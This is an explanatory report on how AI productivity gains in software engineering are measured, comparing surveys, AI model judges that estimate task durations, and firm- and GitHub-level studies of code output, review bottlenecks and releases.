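None of the seven cases clearly supported a tenfold gain in value. These were the most extreme answers, though, so they show little about the typical respondent. METR didn't examine people who gave low answers in the same way, and some of them may have underestimated their gain.

METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may have lowered their answers, possibly by too much, because they knew that developers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. Or AI may help METR's staff less, because they do different work or have fewer chances to switch to tasks that suit it. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff's answers are more accurate, which would mean that other people's are too high. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but timing the work of both groups could.

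The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. This fits the belief that AI is very useful at work, but METR considers it weak evidence. METR estimated salaries by giving Claude Opus 4.6 each person's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their whole estimated pay. Employers also receive most of the value of their employees' extra work.

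### Whether surveys overstate the gains

Developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, which is the best reason to distrust surveys. METR also notes that published surveys tend to report larger gains than field experiments. It thinks its own survey respondents might have given lower figures if they had spent longer on the questions.

The gap between surveys and experiments doesn't show how much surveys exaggerate. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. METR's first trial, with 16 developers, is the only field experiment METR knows of that compared people's survey answers with measurements of the same quantity for the same people. Subtracting that trial's error of about 40 percentage points from every later survey result would assume that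 people misjudge every tool by the same amount.

METR argues that surveys are still useful because they are cheap, reach many kinds of workers and are easy to run inside AI companies. Other methods have weaknesses too. For example, data from everyday use of AI tools cover a huge range of work, but it is hard to separate the tools' effect from the choices of the people who use them. Surveys can also cover things that timing tasks can't measure, such as how carefully people review an agent's work.

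For companies that want to know how much AI speeds up their research, METR recommends carefully defining what they are measuring and asking about value instead of speed. It also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because they may be less optimistic about the gains than the employees who use the tools.

Atlassian's results suggest that managers may be no more cautious than developers. In 2025, Atlassian found that 70% of managers thought AI saved their team ten or more hours a week, and 68% of developers reported such savings for themselves. In 2026, according to Inside IT, only 42% of leaders believed they were measuring the right things to demonstrate AI's productivity gains. Managers who only hear from developers that AI is helping will repeat the developers' mistakes, while those who have compared similar projects before and after a team adopted AI may have better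 information than the developers.

METR would also shorten its questionnaire, since many respondents found it tiring, and survey the same people again in later years. In March 2027 it could compare the value gain they report with the 2.5x they expected. If they report 2.5x, they predicted their own later beliefs accurately, but both the forecast and the later report could still be too high.

The question about salary could be a more serious test if the answers had consequences. METR suggests taking away respondents' AI tools for a month with some probability, which would give them a reason to name a realistic price. Some respondents would then have to work without AI, which is the problem that surveys avoid.

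## Using AI models to estimate task durations

A developer who answers a survey has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. A model judge, an AI model used as the estimator, can make the same guess from a record of the work, and it can do so for thousands of tasks without interrupting anyone. The method has three steps:

1. The judge reads a record of work done with AI, such as a conversation, a coding agent's log or the finished code.
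2. It estimates how long a skilled person would have needed to produce the same result without AI.
3. Researchers divide that estimate by the time the person actually spent, which gives the speedup factor.

If the judge estimates that a bug fix would take two hours without AI and the log shows 30 minutes of work with it, the speedup factor is 4x, or 75% less time. If the fix would really have taken one hour, the true factor is only 2x. A judge that always estimates double the true time therefore doubles every speedup factor.

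### 100,000 conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applied this method to 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service. The conversations covered software, teaching, financial analysis and other work. Claude itself estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by 80%, a speedup of 5x. At the extreme, people spent 11 minutes on curriculum development that Claude estimated would have taken 4.5 hours without AI.

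Claude also estimated the time people spent with AI. Anthropic's prompt told it to include reading, typing, checking and any directly relevant work outside the conversation, but the transcript doesn't show work done elsewhere. Suppose someone gets a script from Claude in ten minutes and then spends 50 minutes fixing it on their own. If writing it by hand would have taken two hours, the real saving is 50%, but an estimate based only on the conversation would be 92%. Anthropic acknowledges that this could make its estimated savings too large, and that randomised trials have typically found smaller ones. People also tend to give Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, so the 80% saving doesn't apply to the rest of their work.

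Anthropic ran different versions of the prompt on 1,800 conversations to check whether the wording mattered. The estimates from these versions correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, so the wording made little difference to which tasks got long estimates. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

### The check against JIRA tickets

Anthropic tested how accurately Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimates task durations using 1,000 JIRA tickets from open-source projects, each with a developer's estimate and a tracked working time. Claude saw only the ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar work took.

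| Estimator | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation on logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten example tickets with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Spearman's rank correlation depends only on the order of the tasks. It is 1 if the estimates put them in exactly the right order and 0 if the estimated and actual orders are unrelated. As a rough guide, an estimator with a rank correlation of 0.50 picks the longer of two tasks about 67% of the time, and one with 0.44 about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

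The other measure, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and actual times, depends on how far apart the times are as well as on their order. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in logarithmic times that the estimates account for, which is 45% for the developers and 21% for Claude. Anthropic's description of Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' is fair for ranking but generous on this second measure.

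Unusually short and long tickets affect the second measure more, so the developers may have been better at recognising those tickets. They may also have adjusted their work to fit their own estimates, which would raise their correlations on both measures.

The check has two limitations. It tested Claude on ticket descriptions, whereas in the main study Claude worked from whole conversations. It also tested only the estimates of time without AI, so it doesn't show whether Claude can tell how long a person spent using AI.

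### How compressed estimates distort a saving

Claude's estimates for the tickets were compressed, meaning too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. Neither correlation necessarily reveals this. In the invented example below, AI halves the time of every task, and the judge's estimates are too close to four hours:

| Real time without AI | Judge's estimate | Time with AI | Change in time according to the judge |
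|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 hour | 7.5 minutes | −88% |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 30 minutes | −75% |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | −50% |
| 16 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours | 0% |
| 64 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours | +100% |

Both correlations between the judge's estimates and the real times are 1, yet AI seems to save a lot of time on short tasks and to double the time on the longest one. A judge with compressed estimates will therefore overstate AI's savings in a set of mostly short tasks and understate them in a set of long ones. Anthropic found that Claude's estimates were also more often too high than too low, which would inflate the savings further.

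Some compression of estimates toward the average is reasonable when a judge has little information about each task. Kahneman and Tversky's correction for human estimates deliberately makes the same adjustment. A judge that sees more of the work should need less of it.

### METR's coding agent transcripts

In February 2026, METR published an analysis of much fuller records, 5,305 transcripts from the coding agent Claude Code that seven of its technical staff produced in January. GPT-4o first summarised what the agent did in each transcript, keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the same work.

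GPT-5 was instructed to count only successful work. Requests that the user rejected or abandoned counted as zero, as did time spent setting up agents. GPT-5 was also supposed to ignore trivial bugs that the agent introduced and then fixed, since an experienced engineer wouldn't have made them.

METR calculated the time people spent from the logs. It divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted each window in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing three agents in it, so overlapping tasks didn't inflate the total.

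The windows are still a rough measure and can undercount or overcount work. If someone sends a message at 10:02, reads the agent's code and replies at 10:36, only 20 of those 34 minutes are counted. Typing one line and then taking a break counts as ten minutes, even though the work took a few seconds.

| Staff member | Hours a day with Claude Code | Average number of main agents running | Speedup factor |
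|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 2.3 | 11.6x |
| B | 4.1 | 1.5 | 6.3x |
| C | 3.9 | 1.4 | 5.1x |
| D | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.9x |
| E | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.3x |
| F | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.2x |
| G | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.1x |

Allowing for day-to-day variation, the factors range from about 1.5x to 13x. Person A's figures imply roughly 130 hours of an engineer's work every day. Person A writes detailed plans so that agents can work alone for one to three hours or more, and often has more than ten sessions open. METR thinks running several agents at once may raise the factor, though a sample of seven people is too small to establish that.

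Person A's most extreme transcript had a factor of 196x. In it, Person A sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, which GPT-5 estimated would have taken a person 785 minutes.

METR checked the judge against only 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated task durations for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated another eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the correlation between their logarithms was 0.83.

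That is higher than the 0.67 developers achieved on the JIRA tickets, but the two figures measure different things. The JIRA check compared estimates with tracked time, while METR compared the judge's estimates with the staff's, so a judge that made exactly the same mistakes would have scored a perfect 1.

### Why METR's factors are a soft upper bound

Amy Deng, who wrote the analysis, calls the factors a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made these people. One reason is that the judge gave longer times than the human estimators in most of the 34 cases. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also processed each transcript separately, so if a later session undid some work and repeated it, both attempts could count. Its estimates were for a generic experienced engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have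 done faster.

Task substitution is another reason. Among one person's eight pull requests, work they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand.

The factors also leave out the rest of the working day. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours with Claude Code at 4x and four hours in meetings. The researcher does 20 hours' worth of work (16 plus 4) in 8 hours, a speedup of 2.5x.

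The bound is soft because some errors could put the true savings above it. For example, these staff might save additional time with AI tools other than Claude Code, though Deng thinks this is unlikely.

Several staff members also estimated their own speedup at the end of a day's work. Every answer was below the judge's figure for that person, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. This suggests that the judge's factors are too high. But these answers are guesses too, and METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey. METR proposes testing the method on a randomised trial to see whether the judge's factors match the measured change in time.

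### Engineer effort in OpenAI's Codex repository

A model can also estimate task durations from finished code, which is public for many projects. The research group Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models estimated how long each of 7,524 merged pull requests would have taken one engineer by hand, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. For each of 41 core contributors, it then added up the estimated hours for each day on which they had recorded changes.

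Code alone doesn't show how long anyone worked, so Epoch AI couldn't calculate a speedup factor. Instead, it counted the days with more than 24 hours of estimated work, which nobody could have done by hand in a day.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 estimated hours or more | 24 estimated hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
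| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2.0% in the first row represents only two days, so the next two quarters are a better starting point. The share of days above 24 hours rose about tenfold from there.

The three judges' estimates ranked pull requests similarly by size, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a log scale, but differed on how long the work would take. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate is twice the real time, a "24-hour" day contains 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could do without AI. Recorded dates can also exaggerate a day's work, because an engineer who works on a change for three days but records it only on the third can appear to have done it all in one day.

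Errors like these affect every quarter, so the rise is more reliable than the level. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. When it gave the judges more reasoning effort on 20 pull requests, the median estimate changed by about 10%, and giving them the full code as well made almost no further difference. The estimates are therefore fairly stable, but Epoch AI had no measured times to check whether they are accurate.

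### A vendor's estimate for its own product

Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes how the company uses a model judge to show customers how much work its coding agent, Devin, does. The judge first discards sessions that produced nothing useful, including any whose pull requests nobody merged. It then estimates how long a person would have needed to do the work in the remaining sessions, excluding anything the user had worked out before asking Devin.

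Cognition asked 126 users how long 258 of their sessions would have taken without Devin. It used 25 sessions to develop the judge and the other 233 to test it. The logarithms of the judge's and users' estimates had a correlation of 0.74, and about half of the judge's estimates were within a factor of two of the user's. Like METR's check, this test used human estimates as the reference. The users had volunteered, and those interviewed knew they were talking to Devin's maker.

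The judge's original estimates were only about half as long as the users'. Cognition corrected them with the formula

$$h = 2.28 \times m^{0.923}$$

where *m* is the judge's estimate in hours and *h* is the corrected one. An estimate of one hour becomes 2.3 hours, and an estimate of four becomes 8.2. If the users exaggerated how long the work would have taken, this correction copies their exaggeration into every later estimate. METR's judge, by contrast, usually gave longer times than people did, so model judges don't err in one consistent direction relative to human estimates.

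Even after the correction, the users' estimates added up to 1.4 times the judge's total, because the correction works on a logarithmic scale. If the judge estimates two hours for each of two tasks and the users estimate one hour and four hours, the differences cancel on that scale, but the judge's total is four hours and the users' total is five. Cognition does not correct this gap and describes its totals as deliberately conservative. They are lower than the users' estimates, but may not be lower than the actual time.

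Cognition also tested how much information the judge needs. The number of changed lines accounted for 27% of the variation in the users' estimates on a logarithmic scale, compared with 54% for the judge given the full record of Devin's work. A judge given only Devin's edits did better than the line count but worse than the judge with the full record, because the edits don't show work such as tracking down the cause of a bug. Epoch AI's judges had descriptions and code but no record of the work, so they probably missed some of this too.

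The system reports how many hours of engineering work Devin delivered. To calculate the time saved, a customer would still have to subtract the hours its engineers spent instructing Devin and reviewing its code.

### Human hours in the AI labs' own reports

AI companies also use estimated human time to describe how difficult their agents' tasks are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, does this for tasks that the company's researchers had delegated to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%.

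The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. OpenAI had used similar bands in an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026). There, an AI classifier decided whether the agents had succeeded, but OpenAI didn't say how it had estimated the human hours or whether it had checked them against measured times.

Errors in the estimated hours can change the success rates calculated for each duration band. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 40% of three-hour tasks. If 40 half-hour tasks are wrongly placed in the two-to-four-hour band with 60 three-hour tasks, the band's success rate is 56% instead of 40%.

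A constant error of this kind wouldn't by itself make success rates rise, so it doesn't explain why they have doubled since March. But OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, success rates would rise even if the agents hadn't improved.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic weighted each task by human working time and calculated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. The calculation relied partly on Claude's own ratings. If the working times are estimates that understate the difference between short and long tasks, long tasks count for too little. The 26% would then be too high if Claude leads a smaller share of long tasks than of short ones.

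### Newer models as estimators

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate how long tasks would take humans, given the task descriptions and a few examples. On SWE-bench Verified, whose time labels are themselves estimates, both models' estimates were compressed into a narrow range and barely distinguished the longer tasks from one another.

On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, both models ranked the problems by duration roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. The recorded times are those of the first people to solve each problem. An ordinary expert would take longer, so the models' estimates may be less wrong than they appear.

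Liu and colleagues propose estimating a task's length from which models can solve it, without asking any model for a time:

1. Run many models on many tasks and record who solves what.
2. Fit a statistical model that gives each task a difficulty and each AI model an ability, so that a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability.
3. Use METR's tasks, which have known human times, to convert difficulty into time. Each extra point of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as long.
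4. Apply the same conversion to new tasks.

On Cybench, 92% of these estimates were between half and twice the recorded time, much better than the two models' estimates from the task descriptions. But the test left out problems that no model had solved. The method also needs many models to attempt the same task, which is practical for a benchmark but not for a bug that a developer wants fixed once. It also assumes that the difficulty of a task for AI increases linearly with the logarithm of human time, but Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and found that this is wrong for short tasks.

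Models are even worse at estimating how long they themselves will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four families of models on 68 tasks and found that their forecasts were four to seven times too long, often minutes for work that took seconds. When the models worked as agents over several steps, their estimates were off by a factor of five to ten.

Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer, choosing pairs in which the task that sounded harder was quicker. GPT-5 was right 18% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the models were asked afterwards how long the tasks had taken, their answers could still be ten times too long or too short.

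Garikaparthi argues that models learn facts about durations in training but have no experience of their own running time. Someone planning a day around an agent is therefore better off ignoring its forecast and using the logged start and end times of similar jobs.

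## From time saved on tasks to software delivered

A developer whose tasks take half as long with AI may not deliver twice as much software. AI changes which tasks people choose to do, so the time saved on today's tasks may not apply to the work they would have done without AI. New code also has to go through review, testing and release, which may be no faster than before.

### Old tasks and new tasks

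Amy Deng's researcher spends half of an eight-hour day on work that AI makes four times as fast. Without AI, that day's tasks would take 20 hours, so the speedup on them is 2.5x. If the researcher instead split the day that way before having AI, the four hours of work that AI speeds up would shrink to one. The day's work would then take five hours, a speedup of only 1.6x.

AI speeds up the same kind of task by the same factor in both calculations, but the list of tasks differs. If *s* is the share of the day that goes to tasks AI speeds up by a factor *g*, the two results are

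$$\text{gain on today's tasks} = s\,g + (1-s) \qquad \text{gain on pre-AI tasks} = \frac{1}{s/g + (1-s)}$$

As *g* grows, the first figure rises without limit, but the second cannot exceed 1/(1 − *s*), which is 2x here, because the other four hours remain.

Model judges read records of work that people did with AI, so they measure the gain on today's tasks. METR thinks the tasks in its randomised trials probably fall between the two lists.

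Under some simplifying assumptions, the value gain also lies between the two figures. METR illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so the engineer needs some of both. The best plan for an eight-hour day is then to spend half of it on each, with or without AI:

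| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours needed without AI | Hours needed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before AI | 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Day with AI | 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 |

The speedup is 1.67x on the old day's tasks and 3x on the new day's, while the value of a day rises 2.24-fold. The 1.67x speedup is calculated as if the engineer still wrote five documents for every pull request, even though pull requests now take much less time. The 3x speedup is calculated as if the engineer had written as many pull requests as documents before AI, which would have been a poor use of time.

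This ordering holds if people know which tasks AI speeds up and choose their work accordingly. Developers in METR's first trial were wrong about AI's effect, and METR accepts that such mistakes could reverse the order.

The value gain also depends on how well extra code can make up for less of everything else. In a July note on AI researchers, METR (2026) gives the formula

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

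Here *U* is the researcher's overall gain, *β* is the share of time spent coding before AI, and *g* is the speedup on coding. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is 0 if the researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and higher the more easily one can replace the other. For someone who used to code half the time, the results are:

| *σ* | Gain if coding is 4x as fast | Gain if coding takes no time at all |
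|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6x | 2x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 4x |
| 1 | 2x | No limit |
| 2 | 2.5x | No limit |

When *σ* is 1, people divide their time the same way before and after AI, so the four-and-four split describes both days. Deng's researcher would then have a gain of 1.6x on old tasks, 2x in value and 2.5x on new tasks. METR doesn't know which *σ* is right for AI research, so it tries a range of values.

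### Tasks that people do because they are cheap

Task substitution makes the gain on new tasks most misleading when people take on work they would never have done by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) write that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests they were worth little compared with the effort of building them by hand.

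That argument gives only an upper limit on an app's value. If an app would take 100 hours to build by hand and nobody builds it, it is presumably worth less than 100 hours of work, but it could be worth 5 hours or 90. Once AI cuts the job to one hour, the speedup is 100x in either case, while the net gain is 4 hours of work if the app is worth 5 and 89 if it is worth 90.

This kind of substitution seems common. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes a study of a 200-employee technology company where workers revived long-postponed tasks because AI could "handle them" in the background.

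Substitution can also distort estimates for the whole economy. Anthropic's researchers combined the 80% time saving in Claude conversations with an estimate that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, to calculate a productivity gain of roughly 17%. METR thinks this is probably too high. Someone who translates a paragraph five times as fast with Claude may not get the same speedup on the rest of their translation work.

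### When reviewers can't keep up

Even if developers do the same tasks with AI as they did without it, review can limit how much they deliver. Suppose a team writes 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 22. With AI, the team writes 30 but can merge only 22, so output rises by 10% while coding has sped up by 50%. The queue grows by eight pull requests a week. After ten weeks, 80 are waiting, and a new one takes more than three weeks to reach a reviewer. Writing code even faster would lengthen the queue without increasing the number merged.

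Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs of such a bottleneck in data from 718 firms. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams. They cover about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, meetings and updates to Jira tickets.

Chen and Stratton use staggered difference-in-differences, a method that relies on firms having adopted AI at different times. If pull requests rise by 30% at a firm that adopts AI and by 8% over the same months at firms that don't, the method attributes the other 22 percentage points to AI. This assumes that, without AI, pull requests would have grown at similar rates at all of these firms. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take. But if firms tend to buy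 AI tools just as they start to grow faster, the method will overstate the tools' effect.

| Measure | Effect of AI assistants | Effect of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three effects of agents are statistically significant, but for assistants only the effect on commits is significant. These effects are averages for whole firms, including engineers who barely used the tools, so regular users may gain more.

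Chen and Stratton measured what the firms delivered by counting resolved Jira issues, which close once the work is in use, and completed epics, which are whole projects or features. Both rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance. For agents, the data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revisions.

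Counting issues would miss some of the growth if each issue had become bigger. Chen and Stratton therefore used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that the predicted time had changed. Firms might also have used AI to deliver the same output with fewer people. There was no clear fall in employment, although the estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a drop of up to 13.8%.

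One company dealt with its review bottleneck by giving much of the reviewing to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this software company, whose chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year of June 2025. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper links a rise of about 1.5x to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the increase affected everyone at once, and the data can't show how much of it AI caused.

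Over the same period, the company's total number of pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had twice as much to review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company judged its success by the number of merged pull requests, which did not reflect this change. That number also did not reflect that pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measure would miss bugs that nobody had noticed yet.

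Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code needs more review than other code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code. A second study, by He and colleagues, found about 9% more human comments but no increase in rounds of discussion.

The agent and the size of the change also matter. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that their pull requests in popular repositories were no more likely than people's to have security weaknesses. However, the odds that developers later reversed a change were more than twice as high for the worst agent as for the best. Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first review, but they were also about eight times the median size of the others.

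Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, described the same bottleneck in a June 2026 talk, according to O'Reilly. She said that writing code rarely slows the team down anymore, and that the delays now come from checking that the code works, reviewing it and keeping it secure.

### From lines of code to releases

A review bottleneck can explain why merged changes grow more slowly than written code, but merged changes don't reach users until someone releases the software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through these stages. They combined public activity with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools, and matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many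 may have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents are those that a developer supervises while they work.

| Measure | Autocomplete, 2022 | Interactive agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
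| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Adding agents that work alone brings the total increase to about 180% for commits and 50% for projects. The total for releases is 30%, which is only the sum of the two figures in the table, because the effect of those agents on releases couldn't be separated out. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a September 2026 MIT Sloan article about the study, Demirer recounts hearing that developers can do in minutes what used to take a day. That speedup is consistent with a 30% increase in releases if writing code was a small part of getting a release out.

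People may adopt a new tool just as they become busier, which would exaggerate its measured effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Even if that 23% came entirely from developers being busier, most of the 109% increase for interactive agents would remain.

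The autocomplete results are also consistent with the 26% rise in completed tasks that *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* found in older experiments at companies. Demirer and colleagues cite research reporting gains of 35–40% from agents, including Sarkar's *AI agents and higher-order work* (2025). Those gains are larger than Chen and Stratton found across whole firms and much smaller than the 109% rise in commits, but the studies measure different outcomes for different groups of users.

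Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. If the previous stage produces *G* times as much as before and the amount of human work stays the same, the next stage produces

$$G_{\text{next}} = \left[\theta\, G^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}$$

times as much, where *θ* is the weight on the previous stage's output. The exponent *ρ* is (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, with *σ* now measuring how easily that output can replace human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. Starting from 3.28 times as many lines, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. Repeating it for the remaining stages gives 1.09 times as many releases, compared with the measured 1.10.

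With these values, unlimited code would increase the next stage's output by at most 59%. Agents raised the number of changed files by far more than 59%, which fits the idea that they help directly with later stages. But Demirer and colleagues chose two values to fit five results, and they call the model highly stylised. The good fit therefore doesn't prove that human work holds releases back.

More releases also don't guarantee more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and it isn't possible to tell which from these data.

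### What a count of code can hide

Anthropic's securities filing contains one of the largest reported increases in code output. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), engineers there each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If useful output had grown as much, an engineer would now finish in about eight days what took a year in 2024.

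Useful output has probably increased much less. In the GitHub study, developers who adopted all three kinds of tool wrote 17 times as much code, but releases rose by less than a third. That ratio may not apply to Anthropic.

A line count can grow because an agent writes long-winded code, adds hundreds of tests, or copies a function instead of reusing it. A high count can also come from rewriting a program that already exists, as with GitHub's 800,000 lines of Rust. A developer who spends a day replacing 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones has done useful work but adds very little to the count.

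Wordy code has less effect on the number of pull requests, but developers can split one change into five, especially when their employer has set a target for the number. He and colleagues found little sign of this at the company they studied, where the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. However, pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than those that added features, and the data don't show whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. A developer who introduces a bug in one pull request and fixes it in another adds two to the count instead of the one that correct code would have needed.

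### What output figures leave out

Output figures can also make AI look less useful than it is, partly because they lag behind changes in how people work. Releases in the GitHub study increased gradually after developers adopted agents, and the measurements stopped after 30 weeks. The company with the doubling target took ten months to get close to it. A project started with the agents of autumn 2026 may not appear in any release count until 2027. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, so they also exclude the newest tools.

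Most output counts don't measure quality. A release that fixes one typo counts as much as one that took a year, and a resolved issue counts the same whether the fix lasts or breaks within a month. If developers use the time AI saves to test their work more thoroughly, the counts may stay flat while the software improves. The software could also get worse without the counts changing, although *Echoes of AI* found no sign that AI-assisted code takes longer to change.

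Demirer and colleagues note that their data don't cover software that companies build for their own use. A script that saves an accounts department an hour a week, for example, isn't counted because it has no release number or ratings. Writing it may also be one of the new tasks that nobody would have done before AI, which make speedups look too large, but the script still has some value.

Developers can also spend the time they save on something other than software. A developer who finishes the day's work two hours early and goes home has delivered no more than before.
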